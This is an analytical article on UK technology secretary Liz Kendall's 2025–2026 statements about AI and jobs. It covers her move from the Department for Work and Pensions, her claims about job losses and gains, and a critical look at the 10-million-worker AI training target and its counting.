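# Liz Kendall's statements on AI, jobs and the labour market

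## From Work and Pensions to technology secretary

Liz Kendall is a British Labour politician who was the UK's technology secretary, in charge of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), from September 2025 to July 2026. In that post, she said that artificial intelligence (AI) would create some jobs, change others and end others. She promised AI training for 10 million workers by 2030 and argued that government could shape the outcome of the change. Kendall came to DSIT straight from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which is responsible for benefits and job centres, so she already had a public record on the purpose of work and what the state owes people without it.

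Kendall has represented Leicester West since May 2010. According to her government biography, *The Rt Hon Liz Kendall MP*, she was at DWP from 5 July 2024, the day after the general election, to 5 September 2025, and then at DSIT until 20 July 2026. Before entering Parliament she worked for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, and for the Labour politician Harriet Harman. She stood for the Labour leadership in 2015 and lost. UKTN's *Who is new Tech Secretary Liz Kendall?* (2025) described her career as more political than technological, like that of her predecessor, Peter Kyle. She left government when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and has been a backbencher since. Burnham abolished DSIT in the same reshuffle.

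### Work, support and obligation at DWP

Kendall set out her plans for DWP in Barnsley on 23 July 2024, less than three weeks after taking charge. *Liz Kendall* (2025), a collection of her speeches on the website UKPOL, includes the text. She complained that the department still focused on unemployment, which she saw as a problem of the past. She was more worried about economic inactivity, which means having no job and either not looking for one or being unable to start soon. Long-term sickness kept 2.8 million people out of work, and nearly a million young people were not in education, employment or training (NEET).

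In a passage she introduced as personal, Kendall said "the benefits of work go far beyond a pay slip". She spoke of dignity, pride, relationships and, for millions of women, independence. Later in the same speech, she said people would have to engage with support, look for work and "take jobs when they are offered".

The Department for Work and Pensions' white paper *Get Britain Working*, published in November 2024, turned the speech into a programme. Its long-term aim was an employment rate of 80%, which would mean more than two million extra people in work. The BBC's *Youth to get 'guaranteed' training in jobs overhaul* put the rate at about 75% at the time. Ministers planned to merge the job centres with England's careers service and gave eight areas £125 million to reduce economic inactivity. They also promised a Youth Guarantee of education, training, or help to find a job or an apprenticeship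 for every 18- to 21-year-old in England. Eight "trailblazer" areas shared £45 million to test it.

The white paper describes the system as one of "mutual obligations". In her statement to the Commons on 26 November 2024, *Get Britain Working White Paper*, Kendall put it more bluntly, saying "if you can work, you must work". She told young people that the government valued them and would invest in them, and that in return for the new opportunities "you have a responsibility to take them up".

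The youth guarantee drew some criticism. Mellor, in *Youth guarantee*, a report for the further-education paper FE Week, quoted a description of it as "a wrapper for several existing initiatives". The Resolution Foundation, in *Get Britain Working White Paper full of good intentions* (2024), was more positive about the direction but judged the measures too small to reach 80% employment and wanted proper funding for the guarantee. It also pointed out that ministers had put off the hard part, benefits.

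Kendall's most disputed proposals at DWP came in spring 2025. She proposed a smaller health top-up to Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for new claims from April 2026. She also proposed tighter eligibility for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps disabled people with extra living costs. In exchange, she offered a higher standard rate of Universal Credit, a further £1 billion a year for employment support, and a right to try a job without triggering a new benefit assessment.

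Kendall defended the package on 21 May 2025 at the IPPR, her former employer. She said that spending on sickness and disability benefits had risen by £20 billion since the pandemic, and that nine in ten of those on PIP when the change took effect would be unaffected by the end of the Parliament. Labour MPs still rebelled, and in July 2025 ministers removed the PIP change from their bill.

In her IPPR speech, Kendall said that the benefits system sorted people into those who can work and those who cannot, and then wrote off everyone in the second group. She said the damage was worst in parts of the Midlands and the North, where whole industries had closed in the 1980s and 1990s and nobody had given the places what they needed to recover. She also said there was "nothing inevitable about Britain's future path". She did not mention AI in that speech, but in the Barnsley speech and the Commons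 statement she described it as a tool for job centres that would give people better information about vacancies and free up advisers' time.

### What carried over to AI

The documents partly support reading Kendall's later speeches on AI as a continuation of the DWP programme, with AI as a new cause of joblessness. In *Science, Innovation and Technology Secretary Liz Kendall's Speech at Labour Party Conference* (Kendall, 2025), given in her first autumn at DSIT, she already acknowledged that people were worried about their jobs and promised that "no one is left behind". In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (Kendall, 2026), her first speech devoted to AI, she announced a Future of Work Unit inside DSIT and listed DWP first among the departments that would supply practical help. She also made DWP a partner in the AI training programme.

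In June 2026, Kendall announced AI training for young people in northern towns, including Blackpool, who were NEET or at risk of it (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). She had earlier named Blackpool in Barnsley and at the IPPR. DWP also has a scheme. *Employment* (Fookes and Western, 2026), a written parliamentary question and a DWP minister's reply, mentions AI placements under the Jobs Guarantee, the part of the Youth Guarantee that pays for work placements.

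The departments, young people and places overlap, but this doesn't show that Kendall's year at DWP was the reason. The remaining evidence is similar wording. At the IPPR she said the country's path was not inevitable, and at Bloomberg she said "change is inevitable, the consequences are not". She also promised at Bloomberg to "protect communities from the mistakes of past industrial change", and in June she contrasted her plans with the 1980s and 1990s, when she said governments had left workers "to cope on their own".

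The parallel about deindustrialisation is the best of these because it rests on an argument that if a government lets an industry go with no plan for its workers, DWP is still paying decades later. Kendall had worked with the figures for 14 months. In the white paper, about a quarter of working-age people in the North East were economically inactive, against just over one in six in the South East. But Labour politicians who have never worked at DWP also talk about the 1980s this way. Shared phrases are weak evidence too. Kendall closed both the IPPR speech and the June 2026 speech by urging her listeners to "get on with the job", which is evidence only of a speechwriting habit.

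Several pieces of the AI policy also have origins outside her time at DWP:

- The Future of Work Unit had been on offer for a year. IFOW, the Institute for the Future of Work, says that a cross-departmental unit of that name was a key recommendation of its Pissarides Review, whose final report it launched in January 2025 with a speech by the then science minister, Patrick Vallance.
- DWP had an institutional claim to a part in AI training whoever ran DSIT. According to Times Higher Education's *Jacqui Smith retains skills minister role in Burnham government*, responsibility for skills moved to DWP in the September 2025 reshuffle, the same one that moved Kendall out of it.
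- The training target began as a goal of 7.5 million workers, which Kendall credited to the prime minister before raising it to 10 million.

Kendall's own account of where her thinking came from does not support the DWP theory either. At Bloomberg and again in June, she cited her history degree. She said AI is a general purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy and changes many kinds of work, as steam and electricity did. The lesson she drew from history was that the countries that adopted such technologies most widely gained the most from them.

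In *24 Months*, an essay from mid-2026, Kendall listed three "hard lessons" from her time as secretary of state: Britain's internet firms had sold up too early, a country without leading companies has little leverage over foreign ones, and control over AI is a matter of national security. She hoped that AI investment would revive old industrial regions, but she did not mention helping workers change jobs. The essay was about British AI companies, so this omission is only weak evidence, but it suggests that the jobs argument was one of several she used and did not shape everything she said about AI.

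Kendall's time at the Department for Work and Pensions probably explains why, when she spoke about AI, she kept returning to young people without work and to towns that had already lost an industry. It explains much less about the policy machinery.

The principle that help comes with duties was a large part of Kendall's programme at DWP, but the published texts of her Bloomberg and summit speeches on AI place no duties on workers. The AI courses are free and optional. What little pressure there is falls on employers. In June Kendall urged them to talk to staff and unions about how they bring in AI, but she announced no law requiring it.

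The reason may be that DWP pays its claimants and can attach conditions to the money, while DSIT had no such power over people in work. A person who loses a job to AI and claims Universal Credit will still face the old obligations at the job centre.

Kendall also left unemployment insurance out of both speeches, which is more surprising. At the IPPR she had said that DWP was consulting on a higher, time-limited payment for people who lose a job after paying into the system. Of everything she worked on at DWP, this looks like the measure best suited to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

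In 2024 Kendall talked mainly about people kept out of work by illness, missing skills or poor support while employers were "desperate to recruit". She told the IPPR that demand for workers was weak in the poorest places, but most of her remedies addressed supply. The worry about AI is of a different kind. It is displacement, the loss of jobs or hiring because AI does work that people did. *Employment* (Khan and Western, 2026), another written parliamentary question and answer, concerns the "risks of job displacement".

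Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or assist with. It differs from displacement, because a highly exposed job may disappear or the person doing it may get more done. Kendall (2026) called Britain's service-led economy "more exposed" to AI in *Prepare or decline*, an essay of 30 November, but that is not in itself a forecast of job losses. The distinction matters for her remedy, training, which helps people who lack the skills for a vacancy but helps those whose employers need fewer people only if there is other work to train for.

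### The end of DSIT

Burnham removed the minister and abolished the department (DSIT) at the same time. Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported Downing Street's confirmation on 20 July, and two days later the government published a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, on where DSIT's responsibilities would go. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, went to the Cabinet Office, alongside a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government. Science and innovation went to the business department under Jonathan Reynolds, and online safety to the culture department. The government reasoned that technology is not a separate sector of the economy and should sit with the policies it affects. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall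 works, disagreed, calling DSIT "a department that made sense" and its creation a rare example of a well-planned reorganisation.

AI was still represented in cabinet after Kendall left the government. Kanishka Narayan, who had been a junior minister under her, became the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*). In a statement quoted in *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe* (Young, 2026), Kendall promised to support Burnham and defended her investments in British AI companies.

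By November she was less satisfied, writing in *Prepare or decline* that AI had not so far been a top priority for government and that one AI minister could not lead the change alone, "especially when there is no longer a dedicated department". She wanted a named AI minister in every department, modelled on the Brexit ministers after the 2016 referendum.

The fact sheet did not specify who would answer for AI's effect on jobs, but in practice DWP has done so. When the Labour MPs Afzal Khan and Catherine Fookes asked about it, in August and November 2026 respectively, Andrew Western, a DWP minister, replied. He listed the AI training programme and its target of 10 million workers, the placements for young people, and the AI Economics Institute, the research body that had absorbed Kendall's Future of Work Unit. Western told Khan that the government was acting to "shape the AI transition in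 a way that benefits workers and the economy". Kendall had by then left both departments. Western's wording was similar to hers, either because the government had kept her wording or because she had been using the government's.

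## What Kendall said AI would do to jobs

Kendall argued that helping workers was part of how Britain would get richer from AI.

### The case for adopting AI quickly

Kendall drew the lesson from history that wide adoption of technology is beneficial. At Bloomberg on 28 January 2026, she said Britain should therefore aim to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. She said it could win the race to get people and firms using AI, but shouldn't try to beat the US or China at building data centres.

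At the AI Adoption Summit on 8 June, Kendall said that if enthusiasts for AI ignored the public's worry about jobs, "people will be far more reluctant to adopt AI", which would be bad for businesses and workers. In March she had told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the more people used AI and saw its benefits, "the less fearful they may become" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). She thought people needed help through the "jobs transition" to feel confident, so spending on workers would also support growth.

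She also said that the best way to protect jobs is to have competitive, growing businesses. The strongest version of this argument is roughly that foreign competitors will use AI whatever Britain does, so a British firm that holds back may lose its customers and then its staff. The country would then have lost the old jobs without getting any of the new ones.

That is persuasive for a law firm or a software company with clients abroad, but much less so for a hotel or a shop, whose rivals are mostly local.

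The weakest step in Kendall's argument is the one from confidence to adoption. Employers usually decide whether to adopt AI, and they can do so while their staff are still worried. Kendall partly answered this in June when she said that workers often understand best where innovation is needed, which suggests that firms that ignore them will adopt AI badly. But she offered no evidence that fear for jobs was holding adoption back. Using AI may also make people more afraid, for example if they watch it do half their job. If adoption goes ahead despite workers' fears, the growth argument for helping them is much weaker, which leaves mainly her argument from fairness.

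In November, Kendall came close to saying that the strategy could also bring forward job losses. She wrote in *Prepare or decline* that some jobs will decline "as AI is more widely adopted". If so, the fastest adopter in the G7 should expect those losses sooner than the other members. It may also get the new jobs sooner, but help for workers would have to keep up.

### Why she rejected a pause

In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech to the defence think tank RUSI on 28 April, Kendall (2026) acknowledged that many people were deeply worried about their jobs and their children's futures. She rejected calls, some of them in Parliament, to pause AI, saying a pause would be "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. She argued that it would signal to the world that Britain was closed to new ideas and leave other nations to exploit the technology to their own advantage.

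In her speech to London Tech Week on 9 June, Kendall said AI posed risks for jobs, livelihoods and inequality, among other things, but that stopping it "wouldn't work even if we tried". She said "we have agency" and called for government to shape the technology instead.

This is a good argument against Britain stopping alone. The most powerful models are American and Chinese, as she pointed out in November, and a British pause would not stop work on them. The argument has little bearing on a pause that the leading countries agreed on.

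A government also has options between pausing AI and pursuing the fastest adoption in the G7. It could let AI development continue but slow its use in particular jobs, for instance by making employers give notice before they replace staff with it. Kendall presented the choice as shaping AI or being left "at its mercy and whim", but that doesn't determine how fast employers should adopt it.

### Who might lose

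At Bloomberg, Kendall mentioned graduates looking for entry-level jobs in finance, business and law, then workers in hospitality and retail, and then, as AI and robotics come together, a much wider range of jobs, including in the public sector.

Kendall introduced all of these with the words "People are already worried". She was reporting what people feared and did not forecast losses in any of those occupations. Her remark about robotics comes closest to a prediction, because she assumed that the two technologies will combine and reach more kinds of work. Shortly afterwards she made her own forecast, "Some jobs will go", without saying whose.

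Five weeks later, Lord Ranger of Northwood told Kendall at the Science and Technology Committee that she had said to Bloomberg that AI's impact on graduate entry-level jobs was already significant. She had not said that, but she didn't correct him. Later in the session she said "we already know about the impact of AI on some jobs", without saying which.

The government's own evidence was more tentative. A minister told the Lords in April that hiring was falling faster in occupations more exposed to AI, but that it was unclear whether AI was the reason (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

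In June, Kendall again cited public opinion, saying that a clear majority thought AI would cut more jobs than it created or enhanced, and that only one in ten young people believed society would share the benefits fairly. She put much of this down to fears about first jobs. Her response included an Early Careers Jobs Alliance of unions and businesses, with an initial £20 million, to map how entry-level work was changing.

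### Who might gain

Kendall was more definite about job gains. "We know that AI will create more good jobs", she said at Bloomberg, adding that this was already happening in the AI growth zones, the areas the government has chosen for data centres and other AI infrastructure.

Kendall changed both her figure for jobs in the zones and her description of whether those jobs already existed. In January she said the government had launched four zones to create more than 10,000 jobs. A week later, in the Commons exchange recorded in Hansard's *AI* (2026), she spoke of "15,000 new jobs" in five zones. In March she referred to 15,000 jobs "in the last year", and in June to 15,000 jobs "being created". It is hard to tell from these statements how many people had started work, and she didn't separate construction jobs from permanent ones.

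Even if all 15,000 jobs exist, the zones would employ only about one worker in 2,000, based on Kendall's statement in June that 10 million people were almost a third of the workforce.

Her other examples were two companies, the Newcastle software firm Sage and the Bristol chip designer Graphcore, and in June she added the self-driving car company Wayve. She gave no employment figures for any of them. Kendall told the Lords committee that Sage sells AI products that let small businesses spend less time on accounting and human resources. That is useful to the businesses and probably good for jobs at Sage, but it makes Sage an awkward example, because some of the time saved was somebody's paid work.

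In *24 Months*, Kendall wrote that people starting a business used to need tens of thousands of pounds for software developers, marketers and operations, and that AI now gives anyone the equivalent of a brilliant developer and an experienced adviser for £20 a month. The founder benefits and may later hire people for a business that would otherwise not exist, but the developers and marketers lose a customer, which Kendall did not mention.

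At London Tech Week, Kendall said that if Britain won 5% of the world market for AI chips, it would gain $50 billion in revenue and tens of thousands of well-paid jobs. She expected that market to reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s.

Kendall's best-known example of AI changing a job was a primary school teacher in her constituency who used it to plan lessons. He saved the equivalent of 30 days a year, which gave him more time with his pupils and his own children. This is one man's experience, and he is well placed to benefit because his class still needs a teacher in the room. Kendall said in June that the government wanted AI to "enhance people's jobs, not threaten them", but saving time can do either. If seven people in an office each save 30 days a year, their employer gains roughly one person's working year, and can use it to do more work or to employ one person fewer.

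### How the wording changed

Her statements about losses varied over the year:

- On 28 January, at Bloomberg, Kendall said: "Some jobs will go. Others will be created in their place."
- On 4 February she told the Commons, as Hansard records, that AI "will also displace jobs".
- On 3 March she told the Science and Technology Committee that she had "no doubt that some jobs will go", but that others would appear "that we cannot even imagine".
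- On 8 June, at the AI Adoption Summit, Kendall said that "some jobs are at risk".
- On 30 November, in *Prepare or decline*, Kendall wrote that some jobs "will decline" and others will "disappear altogether".

The June version is the mildest of the five, since a job at risk may survive. Kendall's language therefore did not harden steadily. This may be because her audience in June included many companies she wanted to adopt AI, although the Bloomberg audience was also a business one. She had also become more careful about gains. In January she said she knew that AI would create more good jobs, and in June she said it had "huge potential" to do so.

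Kendall's November statement is the bluntest, made when she no longer had a government line to keep to. It is also more precise than "Some jobs will go", which could mean that particular employers will cut posts or that whole occupations will end. She distinguished between occupations that shrink and those that vanish. Workers need different help in each case, because they may find a similar job with another employer if their occupation shrinks but have to learn a new occupation if it vanishes.

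What stayed the same was the reassurance. In January, February, June and November she added that this always happens with new technology.

In office, Kendall put no number on the job losses in any of these speeches or hearings. In the Commons on 4 February, the Labour MP Lorraine Beavers asked what assessment she had made of AI's potential effect on the level of employment. Kendall cited the 15,000 new jobs, acknowledged that AI would displace others, and listed what the government was doing. Two days later, in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) gave a reason for the lack of a figure, which was that DSIT's own assessment had found "significant uncertainty over the nature and extent of this impact".

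That is a fair reason not to publish an estimate, but the government was more willing to give a figure for the benefits. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, another written answer, called the future scale of change uncertain but said around 35% of UK jobs were predicted to benefit from productivity gains. This is not a forecast of new jobs, since employers may need fewer workers if each one is more productive.

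At RUSI, Kendall said that on current trends, by the end of 2027 AI would do in hours what takes software engineers weeks. She did not say how this would affect them.

### What the history can show

Earlier technologies ended some jobs and created others, and Kendall was right that people often fail to foresee the new ones. But a worker who is about to lose a job needs to know when the new jobs will come, where they will be and who will get them, and can't learn this from the fact that new jobs have always come before.

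Kendall's account of the Industrial Revolution is more cautious than the slogan. She told the Science and Technology Committee that she had looked at people's fears, at "what happened initially", and at the later decisions by government and other organisations that improved pay, protections and conditions. By this account, workers' lives improved after a delay, and partly because of those decisions. This supports her view that government matters, but it also means that the first workers affected may do badly even if later ones do well.

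The delay matters more with AI because Kendall expected the change to be fast. At Bloomberg she called it "an Industrial Revolution in a decade". The Industrial Revolution took generations, so many people could finish their working lives in an old trade while their children learned a new one. A decade is too short for that, and faster technological change doesn't guarantee that new employers will appear faster.

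In September, Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, warned that tax revenues would fall and welfare costs would rise if AI removed jobs faster than new ones appeared (International Business Times UK, *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy*, 2026). That would leave the government with less money for the support Kendall was promising, just when more people needed it.

The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, led by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, had already been more cautious than Kendall. Vickers, a reporter for PoliticsHome, quoted its warning that AI would replace some jobs and augment many, and that "an unknown number will be created". Kendall's phrase "others will be created in their place" sounds like one new job for every job lost, though she never quite promised that.

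In *24 Months*, Kendall wrote that with the internet and mobile phones "the jobs, the returns, the tax revenues went elsewhere". She used this to argue, reasonably, for backing British AI companies. It is also some of the best evidence against easy optimism about where AI's new jobs will be, because it shows that a technology can create plenty of jobs without creating them in the country that loses the old ones.

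The same can happen within a country, as Kendall's own contrast with the 1980s and 1990s suggests. New jobs appeared in Britain in those decades, but too few of them in the towns where the pits and factories had closed. Technology was only one cause of those closures, so the parallel with AI is loose. But if the comparison holds, it weakens the reassurance that new jobs always come, because they came then and those towns still suffered. It still supports government action, provided that action is better this time.

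In March, Baroness Nicholson of Winterbourne asked Kendall how the government would train people who had lost their jobs to do something completely new. She ruled out jobs in AI, saying that other people would take them. Kendall talked about skills and described a visit to San José State University in California, where every faculty was working out what AI would mean for its students. Most students are preparing for a first career, unlike the people Nicholson had asked about.

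Asked again whether those left behind would be a top priority, Kendall said "Absolutely" and pointed to the growth zones on former industrial sites. The zones put some of the new jobs in places that need them, but the data centres there may not hire a local shop worker.

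## The promise to train 10 million workers

Training was Kendall's biggest offer to workers in return for fast AI adoption. At Bloomberg she raised Starmer's target for workers with AI skills by 2030 from 7.5 million to 10 million, including at least 2 million in small and medium-sized firms. The government runs the training programme, AI Skills Boost, jointly with companies such as Google, Microsoft and BT. Most people encounter it through the AI Skills Hub, a website that lists courses.

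DSIT said in its press release for the launch, *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*, that new partners, including the NHS, had made the higher target possible. PwC UK (2026), which built the Hub, still quoted 7.5 million in its announcement that day.

DSIT called this the biggest targeted training programme since Harold Wilson started the Open University, and Kendall repeated the comparison in June. According to an endnote to the press release, about 2 million people have Open University degrees, while AI Skills Boost aims to reach 10 million workers. This compares only headcount, so a worker who takes one short course counts as much as someone with a degree. If 10 million people each took a 20-minute course, they would study for about 3.3 million hours in total, or less than two hours for each Open University graduate, though many of the courses are longer.

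### What a learner does

Any adult in the UK can create an account on the Hub and choose a course. The catalogue had more than 590 courses, from 20-minute modules to master's degrees, according to *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’*, a report for FE Week (Patel, 2026). The beginner courses include Amazon's introduction to generative AI and a Google course on using its Gemini model in office software. They teach people to use simple AI tools to draft text, create content and do administrative work.

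Cress reports in *Government offers UK adults free AI training for work* that 14 courses led to a virtual badge at the launch. Skills England, the government's skills agency, had checked these courses against a benchmark that covers understanding the risks of AI, writing prompts, reading trends from simple AI dashboards and automating routine tasks. In *AI Skills Boost*, the agency's chair, Smith (2026), wrote that the badge confirms its holders "have learned all the AI foundation skills" and suggested putting it on a CV.

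That is a lot to claim for a course that may take less than 20 minutes. Smith described the badge as a reward for completing a course and mentioned no test. An employer who sees the badge on a CV therefore knows that the applicant has covered the right topics, but learns little about how well they use AI.

A beginner can earn the badge for free but may have to pay for further training. Patel found that around 60% of all the listed courses charged a fee, although only four of the 137 from Microsoft, Google and Amazon did.

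### Courses and workers

The target is a number of workers, but the government reports a number of courses. By January 2026 the total was 1,001,147. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer that DSIT published with the launch, lists what went into it:

- every AI course that 11 partner companies had provided since June 2025, from basic literacy to machine learning engineering
- courses taken by the companies' own employees, as well as by their customers and other users
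- courses from One Big Thing, a government training initiative

The companies calculated their own figures. DSIT refused to publish a breakdown by company or course, citing commercial sensitivity, so outsiders can't check progress towards the 2 million workers in smaller firms. The explainer also didn't mention any step to remove students or retired people, who are not workers, from the count.

Some of this training would surely have happened without the programme. Microsoft's UK chief executive said in the launch press release that the company had already trained more than 1.5 million people in AI in the UK, which was more than the whole programme had counted. If big technology companies keep training their staff and customers as before, they could meet much of the target without anyone learning anything extra.

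Kendall announced in June that the total had reached 1.7 million courses by April. How good that is depends on how many courses each worker takes. From the end of April 2026 to the end of 2030 is 56 months, which gives these rates:

| Courses per worker | Workers trained by April 2026 | Courses still needed | Courses needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.7 million | 8.3 million | 148,000 |
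| Two | 850,000 | 18.3 million | 327,000 |

Between January and April the total grew by about 700,000, or roughly 230,000 a month. That is comfortably enough at one course per worker and well short at two. If the partners kept up that pace, they would reach 10 million workers as long as each took no more than about one and a half courses on average. (If "by 2030" means before 2030 starts, the monthly rates rise to 189,000 and 416,000.)

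Assuming one course per worker gives the highest possible number of workers, and the assumption is probably wrong. The Hub encourages people to go on from the foundation courses to others, and employees of a technology company may well take several in a year. The number of workers in April was therefore probably some way below 1.7 million.

Members of the Lords and the Commons asked for a count of people at least three times between March and May. The Lords question was how many users had registered and completed a course through the Hub, and in April Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave the number registered and the total number of courses. Later that month, when asked how many individuals had taken courses through the Hub, Narayan said there was no time to answer before the parliamentary session ended. A new question in May also covered how DSIT tracked this. On 5 June Narayan gave the number of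 people registered on the Hub, 65,965 as of 24 April, and repeated the January course total, but did not say how many people had taken a course.

The 65,965 people registered on the Hub would have had to take about 26 courses each to account for the 1.7 million, so most of the training must have happened elsewhere, on the companies' own platforms and among their own staff. The Hub has grown quickly, from just over 2,000 users in its first seven months (by PwC UK's count) to 55,952 by 19 March. But it still supplies a small share of the total, even though it is the part of the programme best placed to reach workers whose employers offer no training.

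The latest count appears to be 1.7 million. When Fookes asked about AI and entry-level jobs in November, Western restated the ambition to train 10 million workers but gave no progress figure.

### Evidence on pay and hiring

DSIT's explainer cites International Monetary Fund research that found AI skills in the UK are associated with wages about 7.5% to 8% higher within the same occupation. The figure covers AI skills in general, not the Hub's courses specifically. People with AI skills may earn more because they are also better at other parts of the job, or because they build AI systems, which is a much rarer skill than writing prompts. If a badge did raise pay by making its holder stand out, the effect would be smaller once 10 million people had one.

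DSIT also estimated that the programme could add more than £7.5 billion a year to the economy. It assumed that training would raise the average worker's output, about £77,000 a year, by 1%, and multiplied the gain by 10 million. DSIT called the result "highly uncertain".

The explainer gives no evidence that the courses help anyone get hired. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords in April that the government would judge value for money partly through surveys of skills and employability, and through productivity gains, but she gave no results. The government had spent £4 million on the Hub contract by then, or about £60 for each registered learner, though the money also paid for research and outreach. Narayan said the same month that the partners provide the courses "at no cost to government". He added that the government evaluates all the AI training it funds, but his examples, such as conversion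 courses and apprenticeships, did not include AI Skills Boost.

### More help for fewer people

Kendall also backed several schemes that offer each person more than a short course. They are much smaller.

TechLocal has £27 million over four years to help employers "fill or create" up to 1,000 tech jobs around the country, so the total can include existing vacancies as well as new jobs. Universities and colleges can also bid for money to develop AI degrees and graduate traineeships. The OECD's *UK AI Skills Hub* (2026) puts this strand at £7.8 million.

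TechLocal is part of TechFirst, a £187 million programme that Starmer launched in June 2025 to teach tech skills to 1 million young people. In June 2026 Kendall added a target that 40% of them, or 400,000, should be in the most disadvantaged schools. The UK government's *Entry-level jobs support, AI bootcamps and tech training* explains that the number comes from an agreement by the organisations running TechFirst to reach about 800,000 people aged 11 to 18 by 2029, at least half of them in the most disadvantaged schools of each region. Pupils get skills sessions, competitions and events with employers, so "reach" could mean a weekly club or a single afternoon. Education Today's *Government launches Early Careers Jobs Alliance and AI bootcamps* quoted the head of the Digital Poverty Alliance, who welcomed the plan but said that one in five children live in some form of digital poverty and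 that pupils and teachers urgently need suitable technology.

The Early Careers Jobs Alliance, with its initial £20 million, is different because it tries to change what employers do. Mike Clancy, who leads the Prospect union, and Katie Gallagher of the industry body Manchester Digital co-chair it. It is meant to map entry-level work and show firms how to redesign junior roles without shutting out new entrants. It was to start with digital and tech companies and publish a first report in autumn 2026, but does not appear to have published one by early December.

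The bootcamps are the most generous offer and by far the smallest. In the North West, school leavers at risk of unemployment would get free AI training and, if they finished it, a guaranteed paid apprenticeship. Prolific North's *JD Sports, BAE Systems and more on board* reported that the pilot would begin with 60 people aged 16, with a commitment to expand to 1,000 in the coming year. A separate North East pilot offers people aged 18 to 24 who are out of work and education at least six months of work with training in AI. Puresource News, a news-summary site, reported that this pilot had 20 places.

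More than a million people aged 16 to 24 were not in education, employment or training (NEET) in the first quarter of 2026, the most since late 2013, according to Allwork.Space. FE News' *Government backs IN4 Group pilot to create AI apprenticeship pathways* put the North West's share at almost 124,000, or about 2,000 for every place on the first bootcamp. Even 1,000 places would be enough for less than 1% of that group. Starting a pilot small is sensible, and the much larger Youth Guarantee also serves them. But Kendall presented the bootcamps as an answer to AI's effect on young people, and at this size they can only test whether that answer works.

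The North West course began in August, after Kendall had left. Cullen (2026) reported in *AI Bootcamp Launched in North West to Tackle Youth Unemployment* that up to 70 people aged 16 to 21 would get three weeks of training, and that employers would have apprenticeships "on offer" at the end. In June the government had promised a guarantee. The change may only be in the wording, but it matters a lot to a 16-year-old who finishes the course and isn't chosen by an employer.

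There are also few adult apprenticeships in AI so far. A new one, for AI and automation practitioners, had 500 starts between its approval in December 2025 and April 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Apprentices* (2026), a written question and answer. Of those apprentices, 86% had been with their employer for more than a year. This is good for people whose jobs are changing, but it leaves only about 70 starts for people newer to their employer.

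### The critics

When the courses launched, Roa Powell of the IPPR said workers needed more than "just how to prompt a chatbot". She also wanted support for judgement, critical thinking, physical skills and leadership. According to Cress, Kendall argued that the courses would help people feel confident using AI at work. The benchmark also includes the risks of AI, and the Hub lists more advanced courses. That is a fair defence of the courses as a first step, but it doesn't address Powell's point about the skills that keep someone employable when AI does the routine tasks. Teaching people to automate those tasks may even bring the problem on sooner.

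A later report suggests that the short courses had not closed the skills gap. *Building an AI-ready workforce* (Grant, 2026), published by the Learning and Work Institute in September, estimated that AI could add up to £80 billion to UK productivity by 2035, but concluded that the workforce did not yet have the skills to adopt it in a transformative way. According to *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion* (Woollacott, 2026), the researchers wanted a Skills Tax Credit to encourage employers to train their staff. The credit would give employers more of the responsibility for training, whereas the Hub largely leaves workers to find a course and the time to take it.

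The adult education experts Patel interviewed had seen something like the Hub before. In 2020 the Department for Education spent more than £1 million on the "skills toolkits", a website linking to free digital and numeracy courses. FE Week later revealed that the published figures counted web hits as registrations, and counted some courses as complete after a user spent three minutes on a page. The statistics regulator raised concerns, the department stopped publishing the data, and the site closed after two years. Sue Pember of HOLEX, a network of adult education providers, told Patel the lesson was that "take-up and outcomes matter more than headline registration numbers". Pember also found the new Hub hard to navigate and feared it could become a marketing tool for expensive courses.

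Smith had made the government's case for the courses in the launch press release, saying that Skills England had worked with technology companies to make sure the chosen courses had the quality employers need, and that badges would give learners proper recognition. This addresses quality, but Pember's main complaint was about measurement, where the government's position is weak. There is no sign that the partners have inflated their numbers, as happened with the toolkits, but the public has no way to check.

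Training millions of workers on American tools could also deepen Britain's dependence on foreign technology companies. Seven of the programme's 11 founding companies are American, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon alone supply nearly a quarter of the catalogue. They have an obvious interest in teaching people to use their own products. Kendall herself had warned in *24 Months* that a country without leading technology companies has little leverage over foreign ones.

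The government can reply that the courses cost it nothing and that Skills England checks the badged ones. In June Kendall also expanded Bridge AI, a scheme that matches British companies with British AI, to £100 million. Someone who learns to write a good prompt for Gemini can use most of that skill with any British rival. The risk of lock-in is greater for firms. The UK government's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026) describes a package, announced by ministers on 1 December, that combines free training from companies such as Google, Intuit and Xero with cut-price subscriptions to some of their software. A small firm that moves its accounts to one of these products may find it costly to leave when the discount ends.

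### What survived Kendall's departure

Burnham's government kept most of the programme. In a November answer, Western confirmed the 10 million target and free training for every adult. The December package for small firms listed AI Skills Boost as a current programme.

TechFirst moved to the culture department, and its targets became more ambitious. In the UK government's *10,000 young people to get foot in the door* (2026), published in October, ministers brought the deadline for reaching 1 million pupils forward a year, to 2028, and kept the target of 400,000 from disadvantaged schools. They also added 10,000 work experience placements in tech over three years. Cullen had reported in August that TechFirst had reached just over 100,000 young people since summer 2025, so the programme, now open to all secondary schools, will have to reach pupils much faster to meet the 2028 deadline.

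The bootcamps also continue, and an England-wide scheme is due in summer 2027. Western told Fookes that the government was still developing AI placements under the Jobs Guarantee, which is consistent with the North East pilot's planned start in early 2027.

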